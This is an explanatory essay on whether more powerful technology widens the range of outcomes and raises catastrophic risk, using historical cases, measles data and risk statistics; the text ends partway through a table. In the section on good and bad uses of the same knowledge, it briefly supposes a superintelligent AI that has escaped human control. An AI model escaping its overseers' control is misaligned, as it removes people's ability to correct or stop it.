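# Does more powerful technology widen the range of outcomes, and what does that mean for catastrophic risk?

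## Where the claim comes from and the terms it needs

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into lighter ones. Each split releases energy and neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Engineers can hold this chain reaction at a steady rate to generate electricity, or let it run away in a bomb that can destroy a city. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and within twenty years governments had built both power stations and bombs.

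Few people foresaw the atomic bomb. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would find it absurd that two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US navy's weapons well, predicted that the bomb would never go off.

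Many writers on the long-term future generalise from cases like this to the claim that both very good and very bad outcomes become more likely as technological capability grows. *Capability* means what a society or an actor can bring about with the technology it has. The *reachable outcomes* are those that someone could bring about at a given level of capability. Fission added both cheap electricity and ruined cities to the reachable outcomes.

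### From von Neumann to Ord

An early version of the claim appears in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) by John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and later sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that industry had brought cheaper energy, easier control of human actions and reactions, and faster communication. Because human reaction times had stayed the same, people used the greater speed mostly to carry out tasks over larger areas, not to finish them sooner. For nearly two centuries there was always more area to expand into, and this absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the 1950s the size of the earth was beginning to limit that expansion. Von Neumann thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

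The later pages of the essay, reprinted with annotations on a blog as Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), turn from geography to technology in general. Von Neumann treated nuclear weapons as extreme examples of a class of technologies that also includes useful ways of releasing energy. He expected climate control to follow the same pattern, since the knowledge needed to improve the weather would also serve climatic warfare. The more useful a technique could be, he wrote, "the more unstabilizing" its effects could be too. On this view, the danger comes from technological power itself rather than from any single invention. This is close to the modern claim, but von Neumann linked usefulness to instability, largely took the benefits for granted, and did not ask how far apart the best and worst futures lay.

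MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes a 1994 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets where intelligent creatures discover science and learn to save lives and to take them, "both on unprecedented scales". Some of these civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and get safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan was describing a spread of outcomes as well as a danger, because civilisations that made the same discoveries met different fates. "Time of perils" has since become the name for the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level.

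It is less clear whether the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that technology widens the range of outcomes. In the passages MacAskill collects, Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history (1984) and the coming period humanity's "most dangerous and decisive" (2011), after which our descendants might spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that the twentieth century was probably the best and the worst so far. That remark describes great good and great harm occurring in the same century, which requires no uncertainty, whereas a range of outcomes includes what might have happened instead. MacAskill also notes that Parfit's written work asserted the importance of the period without giving arguments for or against it.

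Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, supplied the vocabulary of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) mentions "unprecedented opportunities" at the outset but is mostly about ways things could go terminally wrong. Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, when some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people at the time had to act on what they knew.

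In an article that accompanied the publication of *Our final hour* (Rees, 2003), the cosmologist Martin Rees wrote that human choices in this century could secure the perpetual future of life, on earth and far beyond it, or foreclose that future through malice or accident. His reputation as a prophet of doom is therefore only half fair. His best-known sentence leaves out the hopeful possibility, and people often misreport it. As Tickell quotes it in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the odds are no better than even that "our present civilisation on earth" will last the century. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave these as the odds that humanity will survive, a much more alarming forecast. Rees (2014), in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, later explained that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, though he thought we would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

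Bostrom's 2009 paper also contains what is probably the clearest early statement that very good and very bad outcomes both become more likely as middling ones become less so. He sorted possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau, and a "posthuman" condition, by which he meant a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life. He argued that the longer the period under consideration, the greater the chance that humanity will at some point have gone extinct, and the greater the chance that it will at some point have become posthuman. The chance of remaining within the narrow range of conditions that people know today keeps shrinking. This argument depends largely on the passage of time, because extinction is permanent and the chance that it has happened can only accumulate. Bostrom also wrote that acquiring a capability does not determine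 how people will use it or whether they will use it at all. In a 2014 book that MacAskill quotes, Bostrom applied the two-sided claim to machine intelligence alone, and gave a significant chance both to extremely good outcomes and to ones as bad as human extinction.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) added a reason for the danger to grow. He writes that our power to improve our condition and our power to inflict harm are both rising, and argues that humanity's wisdom has lagged behind both. His opening example is the Soviet submarine B-59, which US warships were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. The agreement of those two officers would have been enough to launch on any of the three other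 submarines in the group, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

Ord's forecast of rising risk depends on the gap between power and wisdom, not on power alone. If wisdom kept up, the same power would bring less danger. The same pairing appears in current writing about AI. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield the power they are about to gain, as reported in *Fortune* (Kahn, 2026).

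### An invented society

Statistics has exact terms for what these writers describe loosely, and a made-up example can introduce them. The example scores a society's welfare at the end of a century, with 100 for its starting level and 0 for extinction. A society with simple technology may decline a little, stay where it is or improve a little. With advanced technology, it will probably do much better, but it has a small chance of destroying itself. The table adds two variants for comparison.

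| Society | Possible outcomes and their chances | Mean | Variance | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90 (25%), 100 (50%), 110 (25%) | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| Advanced | 0 (2%), 100 (46%), 200 (52%) | 150 | 2,900 | 2% |
| Advanced but safe | 100 (50%), 200 (50%) | 150 | 2,500 | 0% |
| Simple but dangerous | 0 (2%), 90 (25%), 100 (48%), 110 (25%) | 98 | 246 | 2% |

The second column gives each society's *probability distribution*, meaning the possible outcomes and their chances, which add up to 100%. The *mean*, or average, is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its chance. For the advanced society, that is 2% of 0, plus 46% of 100, plus 52% of 200, which comes to 150.

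*Spread* is the general word for how far the possible outcomes lie from their mean, and *variance* is one way to measure it. Variance is the sum of the outcomes' squared distances from the mean, each multiplied by that outcome's chance. In the simple society, two outcomes lie 10 points from the mean, each with a chance of 25%, so the variance is 25 + 25 = 50. In the advanced society, the distances are 150, 50 and 50, and the variance is 450 + 1,150 + 1,300 = 2,900.

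The *lower tail* is the rare and very bad end of the distribution, here the 2% chance of extinction. It contributes only 450 of the advanced society's variance of 2,900. Without it, as in the third row, the variance is still 2,500, although nothing worse than 100 is possible. The simple but dangerous society has less than a tenth of that variance, yet it can die out. Variance is therefore a poor measure of danger. It counts a surprisingly good century the same way as a surprisingly bad one.

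The writers above make two different claims, which correspond to different moves in the table. The claim that only the danger has grown corresponds to the move from "simple" to "simple but dangerous". The claim that outcomes have widened at both ends corresponds to the move from "simple" to "advanced", where the top rises from 110 to 200 and the bottom falls from 90 to 0. Rees in 2003 and Bostrom in 2009 clearly meant the second claim, though much of Bostrom's 2002 paper would fit the first.

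### Outcomes with no way back

A society that ends its century at 90 can recover in the next, but one that ends at 0 is extinct. Extinction is an *irreversible outcome*, which mathematicians call an absorbing state because nothing can leave it. The mean doesn't capture this difference, because 0 is averaged in like any other number even though the society at 200 will face another century of chances and the extinct one will not. Ord points out that people usually learn to manage risks by trial and error, which doesn't work for irreversible outcomes because there is no chance to try again after the first error.

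An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom reached the idea in 2002 by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, for example, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom did not count a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as existential, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He later said the same of a pandemic that killed 95% of the world's population.

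Besides extinction, Ord counts two other outcomes as existential catastrophes, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Bostrom's definition includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and survival, uses a narrower definition that requires a loss of welfare as complete as extinction. If the advanced society got stuck at 100 for ever when it could have reached 200 or more, that might count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but would not under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

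The last term, the *hazard rate*, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The invented advanced society has a hazard rate of 2% a century. If that rate never changes, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, and the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is about 13%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. The society's rate comes to roughly one in 5,000 a year, at least 170 times as much. Natural hazards of this kind also hold steady. Rees remarked that the annual risk from asteroids and volcanoes is the same for us as it was for the Neanderthals. The risk from hazards that people create can rise or fall with what they build and how they behave.

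For this reason, a wider range of outcomes does not necessarily make the long-run prospect worse. The range might widen almost entirely at the top, as in the "advanced but safe" society, or the hazard might fall quickly enough for a society to last. Does greater capability widen the range at the bottom as well as the top? If so, does the risk of catastrophe rise over the long run?

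## Four meanings of a wider range of outcomes

The statement that technology widens the range of outcomes can mean at least four things:

1. More outcomes are reachable than before.
2. A reasonable observer is less certain what will happen.
3. Outcomes actually vary more, over time or between societies.
4. One actor's decision moves the outcome further.

These four claims are easy to confuse in the case of nuclear weapons, because all of them seem true. For many other technologies, only some of the claims hold.

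### What the measles vaccine changed

US regulators licensed the first measles vaccine in 1963. In the ten years before that, measles killed an average of 440 Americans a year and 552 in the worst year, according to *Historical Comparisons of Morbidity and Mortality for Vaccine-Preventable Diseases* (Roush and Murphy, 2007). In 2004, measles killed no Americans. The vaccine made a new outcome possible, a large country with no measles deaths. It also made yearly deaths vary less, because they stayed close to zero.

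Most of the fall in measles deaths, and in how much they varied from year to year, came before the vaccine was introduced in 1963. PBS's *How bad is the measles comeback* gives a range of 4,700 to 14,500 deaths a year for the first decade of national records, which began in 1912.

An outcome can also be reachable long before it happens. Smallpox vaccination became widely known in 1798, yet smallpox killed 2,510 Americans in 1902, by Roush and Murphy's count. The last reported US case came in 1949, and health authorities declared the disease eradicated worldwide in 1980.

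A country can also lose an outcome it has reached. On 17 November 2026, the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held for 26 years, which recognizes that the disease no longer spreads continuously in a country (PBS News, *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?*, 2026). By then, the country had recorded 5,412 confirmed cases and six confirmed deaths that year (USAFacts, *How many measles cases are there in the US?*, 2026). Only 92.4% of kindergarten children had their measles vaccinations (Contagion Live, *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years*, 2026). The vaccine added elimination as a possible outcome without removing the old ones, since a country can always stop vaccinating.

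### Uncertainty and influence

An observer can be uncertain about an outcome that does not vary. Some people feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, but the atmosphere would have stayed intact no matter how many times the test was repeated.

The opposite happened with smallpox in eighteenth-century London. The disease was always present and peaked every two to three years, according to *The decline of adult smallpox in eighteenth-century London*. Deaths varied from year to year, but a Londoner who had noticed the pattern could have guessed roughly when the next bad year was due. Such forecasts work only while the pattern lasts, and this one changed over the decades, often when efforts to control the disease changed. Krylova and Earn (2020) found this by digitising weekly London records from 1664 to 1930 for *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over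 three centuries*.

Having more reachable outcomes doesn't necessarily make the future more uncertain either. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of General Motors. Almost none of the possible ways of arranging matter would produce a working car, but General Motors will very probably produce one because it is trying to. The number of possible outcomes is therefore a poor guide to their probabilities.

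Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological work continues, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, it may be easier to foresee what people will be able to do in the distant future than what they will choose to do. He also doubts that uncertainty always grows with time. For example, it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour into her journey but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five.

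Measuring how much one actor's decision changes the outcome requires comparing what happens after one choice with what would have happened after another. Vasili Arkhipov's refusal to fire a nuclear torpedo in 1962 may have prevented a nuclear war, but the number of nuclear attacks was zero that year, as it was the year before and the year after. By contrast, US measles deaths in the 1910s varied by thousands from year to year, but no single person's decision could have changed them much.

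A person can also have great influence over the future when there is little uncertainty about how it will turn out. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who controls a permanent world regime and could make the future anything from as bad as possible to as good as possible. If everyone knew what the dictator wanted, they could predict the result with confidence, even though it depended entirely on one person.

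The same essay considers a future in which many groups divide the available resources. Suppose each group has an even chance of ending at 0 or at 200 on the welfare scale used earlier, independently of the others. The *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, has the same units as the outcomes and is 100 for a single group. For the average of many groups, it is 100 divided by the square root of their number, which gives 10 for a hundred groups and 1 for ten thousand.

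The average can still fall anywhere from 0 to 200, so the reachable range is as wide as before. The groups also differ from one another as much as before. But the world as a whole has become predictable, and no single group can change it much. This result depends on the groups being independent, so it fails if one group's ruin can spread to the rest.

### Absolute and relative spread

Measles deaths varied less after the vaccine. Recent case numbers also vary less than before the vaccine in absolute terms, but they vary more relative to their average. The United States had 59 cases in 2023 and 285 in 2024, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026). It had 2,289 in 2025 and 5,412 in the first 46 weeks of 2026. The standard deviation of these four figures is about 2,100, slightly more than their mean of about 2,000. In the decade before the vaccine, the country reported an average of 530,217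 cases a year, and the worst year was only 44% above that.

The *absolute spread*, measured in number of cases, is now far smaller than it was in the 1950s, but the *relative spread*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is larger.

This is part of a general pattern. *Measles and the canonical path to elimination* (Graham, Winter and colleagues, 2019) tracks the average and the relative spread of measles incidence in every country from 1990 to 2017. Countries typically start with many cases and little relative variation. As vaccination rises and birth rates fall, cases become fewer but more erratic, and both measures reach zero if the country eliminates the disease.

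This happens because measles needs a steady supply of people who have never had it. Without vaccination, the virus can keep circulating only in communities of more than roughly 250,000 to 500,000 people. Vaccination reduces the supply, so the virus dies out locally and returns in irregular outbreaks. *Think globally, act locally* (Ferrari, Grenfell and Strebel, 2013) notes that earlier models had predicted the extra variation. Real countries follow the path only loosely, moving within 45 degrees of the predicted direction 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

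A wider range of outcomes can also mean larger differences between countries. In *Operational intelligence for immunization recovery*, countries that gave at least 95% of children a first dose had low incidence and fewer extreme outbreaks. Countries below 90% had a higher typical incidence and a much longer upper tail. A vaccine that only some countries use widely can therefore increase the differences between countries while reducing cases in those that use it.

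The choice between absolute and relative spread matters when assessing danger. Suppose a country's average income is $5,000, with a year-to-year standard deviation of $1,000, and long growth raises these to $50,000 and $10,000. Absolute spread has grown tenfold and variance a hundredfold, but relative spread is still 20% of the average.

If famine strikes whenever average income falls below $3,000, the country has become far safer. Assuming incomes follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), the chance of a famine year falls from 2.3% to about one in 770,000. If the threshold rises with income, to $30,000, the chance stays at 2.3%. The minimum people need for food probably stays much the same as a country grows richer, but the income they need to repay their debts may rise with their borrowing. A weapon that could kill everyone fits neither case, because it adds a new worst outcome instead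 of stretching the old distribution.

### The value of the whole future

Observers can also agree about what might happen, and how likely it is, and still disagree about the spread. Consider three possible futures:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- A hundred billion people live very happily on or near Earth.
- Ten thousand times as many people live equally happily among the stars.

An observer who adds up everyone's wellbeing might score these futures as 0, 1 and 10,000, so that almost all of the difference in value is between the two good ones. Another observer, who thinks that value levels off as a civilisation grows, might score them as 0, 0.9 and just under 1, which puts almost all of the difference between extinction and survival.

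*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a related suggestion of Bostrom's, that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they did, the spread in value would depend mostly on how likely the bad ones are. One of the essay's reasons is that groups with different values might divide the future between them, which could put its value almost anywhere between the extremes. The value of the future could then vary enormously without any existential catastrophe.

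The lower tail of outcomes may extend well below extinction. The essay describes a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain, and says it is very implausible that there is any limit to how bad such futures could get.

### Variance and the lower tail

The invented societies showed that variance is a poor measure of danger. Three gambles with nearly equal variances show how far it can mislead:

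| Gamble | Outcomes and their chances | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Chance of losing 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even bet | −10 (50%), +10 (50%) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Rare disaster | −99 (1%), +1 (99%) | 0 | 99 | −9.8 | 1% |
| Lottery ticket | −1 (99%), +99 (1%) | 0 | 99 | +9.8 | 0% |

The even bet has a slightly higher variance than the rare disaster, although someone who takes it can lose at most 10. The lottery ticket has the same variance as the rare disaster, but its buyer can lose only 1.

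*Skewness* measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average of the cubed differences from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps differences below the mean negative and gives large differences much more weight, so a long lower tail usually makes skewness negative.

The economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) looked for a better definition of greater risk in *Increasing Risk*. They started from the *mean-preserving spread*, which moves some probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends while leaving the mean where it was. Replacing a certain 0 with the even bet is a simple example. They proved that three descriptions of a riskier prospect are equivalent:

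- A series of mean-preserving spreads can produce it from the safer one, at least to any desired accuracy.
- It has the same distribution as the safer one with added noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the original outcome.
- No risk-averse person prefers it to the safer one. A risk-averse person here is someone to whom each further gain is worth no more than the last.

Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) later found and fixed an error in the proof, and the conclusions still hold. A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but the variance can also rise without one.

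Their definition comes with a practical test, which uses the average amount by which outcomes fall short of a threshold, counting the shortfall as zero for outcomes above it. One prospect is riskier than another with the same mean if its average shortfall is at least as large at every threshold and larger at some.

At a threshold of −50, the even bet has no shortfall, while the rare disaster has an average shortfall of 0.49 (1% of 49). At a threshold of 0, the even bet's average shortfall is 5 (50% of 10) and the rare disaster's is only 0.99, so neither is riskier at every threshold. Someone who cares only about losses beyond 50 would choose the even bet, while someone who counts every point lost equally and ignores gains would choose the rare disaster. These two people can reasonably disagree, even though both are risk-averse in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense.

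Even a true mean-preserving spread does not always make disaster more likely. Suppose that a 2% chance of losing 50 becomes a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing. The mean is the same and the worst case is worse, but the chance of losing at least 50 has halved. However, a mean-preserving spread cannot make the worst possible outcome less likely, because any probability moved from it to better outcomes would have to be balanced by some moved to worse ones, and there are none. So if extinction is the worst possible outcome, a mean-preserving spread either raises its chance or leaves it unchanged.

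Danger can also increase while the mean and variance stay the same. In *The Precautionary Premium and the Risk-Downside Risk Tradeoff*, Menezes and Wang describe an increase in *downside risk* as moving a gamble from a good situation to a bad one. For example, the "advanced but safe" society from the earlier table, which ends its century at 100 or 200 with equal chances, could face an extra gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing 100.

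If the society takes this gamble only after a good century, it ends at 100 with a chance of 75% or at 300 with a chance of 25%. If it takes the gamble only after a bad century, it ends at 0 with a chance of 25% or at 200 with a chance of 75%. The mean is 150 and the variance is 7,500 in both cases, but only the second can lead to extinction. The two cases also differ in skewness, which is positive in the first and negative in the second.

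Skewness can also fail to show the chance of a disaster, so one has to look at the lower tail itself. *Do investors dislike kurtosis?* compares two symmetric distributions, both with a mean of 5, a variance of 2.8 and a skewness of zero, but one has fatter tails and more weight in the centre.

### How each claim bears on catastrophe

For making decisions, the risk of catastrophe is the probability that a reasonable observer assigns to the lower tail of outcomes. Uncertainty therefore matters, but risk can fall even as uncertainty increases. For example, an observer might lower their estimate of the probability of extinction from 90% to 50%. If extinction is scored as 0 and survival as 1, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, while the risk falls by 40 percentage points.

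Actual variation is evidence about that probability, but it is much better evidence for events that have happened many times, such as epidemics, than for human extinction, which would leave nobody to observe it. A steady record may mean the danger is small, or that people like Arkhipov have so far made the right choice.

How much influence a single decision has affects how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If one person can cause a catastrophe, one bad choice is enough, even when everyone else agrees to avoid it. The same kind of influence makes the world safer when it lets one person prevent a catastrophe, as Arkhipov could.

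People cannot cause a catastrophe beyond their capability, but a reachable one could have almost any probability. Anyone who infers greater danger from greater capability therefore needs a reason to think that people will cause the new outcomes.

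## The argument that capability widens outcomes

The reasoning of von Neumann, Bostrom and Ord amounts to an argument with four premises, although none of them states it in this form:

1. Greater capability enlarges the set of reachable outcomes.
2. The same capabilities serve both good and bad ends.
3. People's choices do not reliably select the good ends.
4. Prevention and control do not improve fast enough to compensate.

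If capability grows and can be used for both good and bad ends, both better and worse outcomes become possible. If people choose unreliably and control lags behind capability, some of the worse outcomes will probably happen. The argument also assumes that people choose well at least some of the time, since otherwise greater capability would only make things worse.

### What people will be able to do

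The case for the first premise is that useful knowledge accumulates. Bostrom defines technology broadly as useful information that people can pass on through their culture, which includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors and machine guns. Each generation starts with most of what its parents could do and adds to it. Technological capability has clearly grown overall, although some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods.

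Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* extends this trend to its limit. It holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that physical laws and material constraints allow. Funding decisions can speed up some capabilities and delay others, but Bostrom expects even the neglected ones to arrive. People may reach them by an indirect route, or general advances may make the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. The history of invention gives this some support. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium.

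The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be too difficult for people ever to master, or people might never develop something they could have developed, even though research continued. But the argument about outcomes requires only that capability keep growing, whether or not every possible technology is eventually developed.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize, a startup that works on automating jobs, makes the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that bans can only delay them. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute agrees that technological forces are powerful but argues that people have steered technology before.

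Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* takes a position between these two. Clancy asks what would happen if human history ran again from shortly after our species evolved. There are so many ways to combine existing ideas that inventors explore only a few, and a technology that gets an early lead, often by luck, tends to keep it. But inventors all work with the same regularities in nature, and they can look ahead, which biological evolution cannot. Clancy concludes that choices can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones probably turn up eventually. This is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture. It also matters for the fourth premise, because the order in which technologies arrive can determine whether a defence is ready in time.

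Obtaining a capability is also different from using it, as Bostrom noted. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists cases in which someone seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology but did not. One is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, whose value is listed as $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

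These cases show that restraint sometimes prevails over large incentives. They are less reassuring about whether restraint reduces danger, because societies can restrict the safer option. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Restraint also has to last, because an unused capability can still be taken up later.

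### Good and bad uses of the same knowledge

Nielsen quotes von Neumann's claim that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen gives the example of mousepox, a disease of mice related to smallpox. Researchers accidentally made the virus far more lethal, and later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. Some people worry that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier.

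Nielsen applies the same reasoning to proposed safeguards. Enhancing human intelligence might help people resist a superintelligent AI that had escaped their control, but it might also give malicious people new powers. Making such an AI perfectly obedient would not be enough either, because a doomsday cult could then use it to do enormous damage.

But many technologies can do much more good than harm. It is hard to think of a use for the measles vaccine that would do as much harm as the vaccine has done good. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill described a more speculative example, far-UVC light. If it works as hoped, lamps in ordinary rooms would sterilise the air and surfaces, and a hostile biologist would find it hard to design a pathogen that survives the light.

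The second premise is therefore more plausible for broad knowledge, such as virology, than for particular devices. Even when one technique can both help and harm, the benefit and the harm may not be equally large. Industrial plants that fix nitrogen from the air supply the raw material for both fertiliser and explosives. The fertiliser helps feed billions of people, many times more than the explosives have killed.

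### Whether people choose the good ends

In the same interview, MacAskill gave an argument for optimism about people's choices. Some people pursue good things for their own sake, but very few pursue bad things that way. Harm mostly comes from self-interested people who ignore the side effects, or from people who wrongly think they are doing good. We can imagine humanity deliberating carefully and then trying to build the best world it can, but it is much harder to imagine everyone getting together to build the worst one. MacAskill called this argument very powerful, although he had also warned that arguments about whether the future will be good are weak evidence.

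He added that most animals in history could do little to improve their circumstances. He expects that most future beings will be able to make plans and act on them, and that their lives will go better as a result.

This is a good reason to think the best possible future is more likely than the worst, but a much weaker reason to dismiss catastrophe, which can happen without anyone wanting it. A virus can escape from a laboratory whose staff are all trying to prevent disease. Factory farming causes great harm as a side effect of producing meat, though few of the people who eat the meat want the animals to suffer. It did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

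Competition can also produce results that hardly anyone would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming yielded more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the foragers they replaced, and Assadi thinks most people would have rejected the change if they could have voted on it.

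Modern societies seem to have more freedom than that, and many keep practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi suspects this freedom may be temporary. Rapid technological change gives competition little time to eliminate practices that are disadvantageous at any one level of technology, and incomes are now far above subsistence. If technology and incomes stopped growing, competitive pressure could return.

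People's aims also vary with their culture, and better technology doesn't guarantee better aims. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not an inevitable result of economic development. The Netherlands was in some sense the first modern economy, yet Dutch petitions against slavery got almost no signatures. He thinks a world with today's technology might be about as likely as not to have banned slavery. Other scholars see abolition as part of a broader movement towards liberalism and democracy, which would make it less of an accident.

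The most serious problem for MacAskill's optimism is that future values may differ greatly from ours. *Convergence and Compromise*, which he co-wrote, argues that present moral agreement is a poor guide to the future. People with different ideals all favour health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, the differences between their ideals begin to matter. Someone who values only pleasure might want to put human minds into a state of featureless bliss, while someone who values satisfying people's preferences might see that as a disaster, because minds in that state would have few preferences left.

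Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres will still be close, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Advanced technology would let people's moral views change more, because people could alter their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different characters. Past moral progress is only limited reassurance, since much of it happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and people might design digital minds that never complain.

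One hopeful reply is that a much richer society might devote most of its wealth to doing good, because after a certain point another luxury adds little to a person's life. Forethought finds little sign of this so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Trade between people with different values is more promising. If one group wants a comfortable, fairly ordinary civilisation and another wants as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted without persuading the other. Partly because of arguments like this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from less than 1% to between 5% and 10% of what it could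 be.

That is much weaker than a confident prediction of a good or bad future. Mogensen makes a similar point about Parfit in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Parfit believed that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which is a much weaker claim than that they will. Uncertainty about future values makes the third premise more plausible because it weakens the inference from people's present good intentions to good results. It also weakens predictions of a terrible future, so it mainly supports a wide range of outcomes.

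### Whether control can keep up

The fourth premise is that our ability to stop people who choose badly, or to limit the damage they do, will not grow fast enough. Von Neumann doubted that a general solution was possible. He thought safety would depend on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which leaves many chances to make a wrong one. Wide access to destructive technology would make safety harder to maintain, because there would be more people to stop.

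A defence may also arrive too late. Nielsen observes that the danger from long-range nuclear missiles depends on whether countries build an effective missile shield before or after many of them have the missiles. The world ends up with the same technologies either way, but it spends years without protection if the missiles spread first.

However, control is itself a capability. Bostrom's broad definition of technology includes institutions and methods of enforcement, so his conjecture applies to the means of preventing harm as much as to the means of causing it. Assadi points out that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global problems. Better lie detection might one day help governments trust each other's promises. Advanced AI systems might enforce rules for a very long time, since people could copy them and reset any whose goals began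 to drift. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, criticises Mechanize on similar grounds. Humanity is not very good at coordinating at present, but it could improve, and a more coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could let people choose their future despite competition:

- A world government bans practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
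- Separate states coordinate strongly enough to do the same.
- Defence becomes so much easier than attack that communities can ignore their rivals.

Assadi argues that if none of these conditions held, it is hard to see how people could avoid an unchosen future. Suppose someone thinks each condition has an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Assadi does not defend any particular figures, but the calculation shows that someone would have to be very confident that at least one condition holds to dismiss the danger.

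The second premise also applies to the safeguards, because a government that could prevent every catastrophe could also oppress everyone. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that empowering a global government to prevent catastrophe would probably increase existential risk overall. MacAskill says that if the emperors Nero or Caligula had developed an AI that could do everything people can, he would worry about the world they made with it even if the AI obeyed them. He adds that many people who gained power tried to make their ideology permanent, but he cannot think of any who hired advisers to help change it.

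Growing control might reduce ordinary disasters while making a permanent tyranny possible. The overall effect depends largely on which capabilities come first and who holds them, and Bostrom's conjecture doesn't cover either.

### A model with two outcomes

A simple model shows how quickly choices and control would have to improve. Suppose a society gains *k* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *k*. A larger *k* stands for greater capability, which raises both the possible gain and the possible loss, as in the first two premises. A larger *p* stands for wiser choices or better control.

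The mean is *pk* − (1 − *p*)*k*, which simplifies to *k*(2*p* − 1). The variance equals the mean of the squared outcomes minus the square of the mean. Both *k* and −*k* have the square *k*², so the variance is:

*k*² − *k*²(2*p* − 1)² = 4*k*²*p*(1 − *p*)

The table gives four examples. The average shortfall is measured from a threshold of 0.

| *k* | *p* | Chance of a loss | Mean | Variance | Average shortfall |
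|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 20% | 6 | 64 | 2 |
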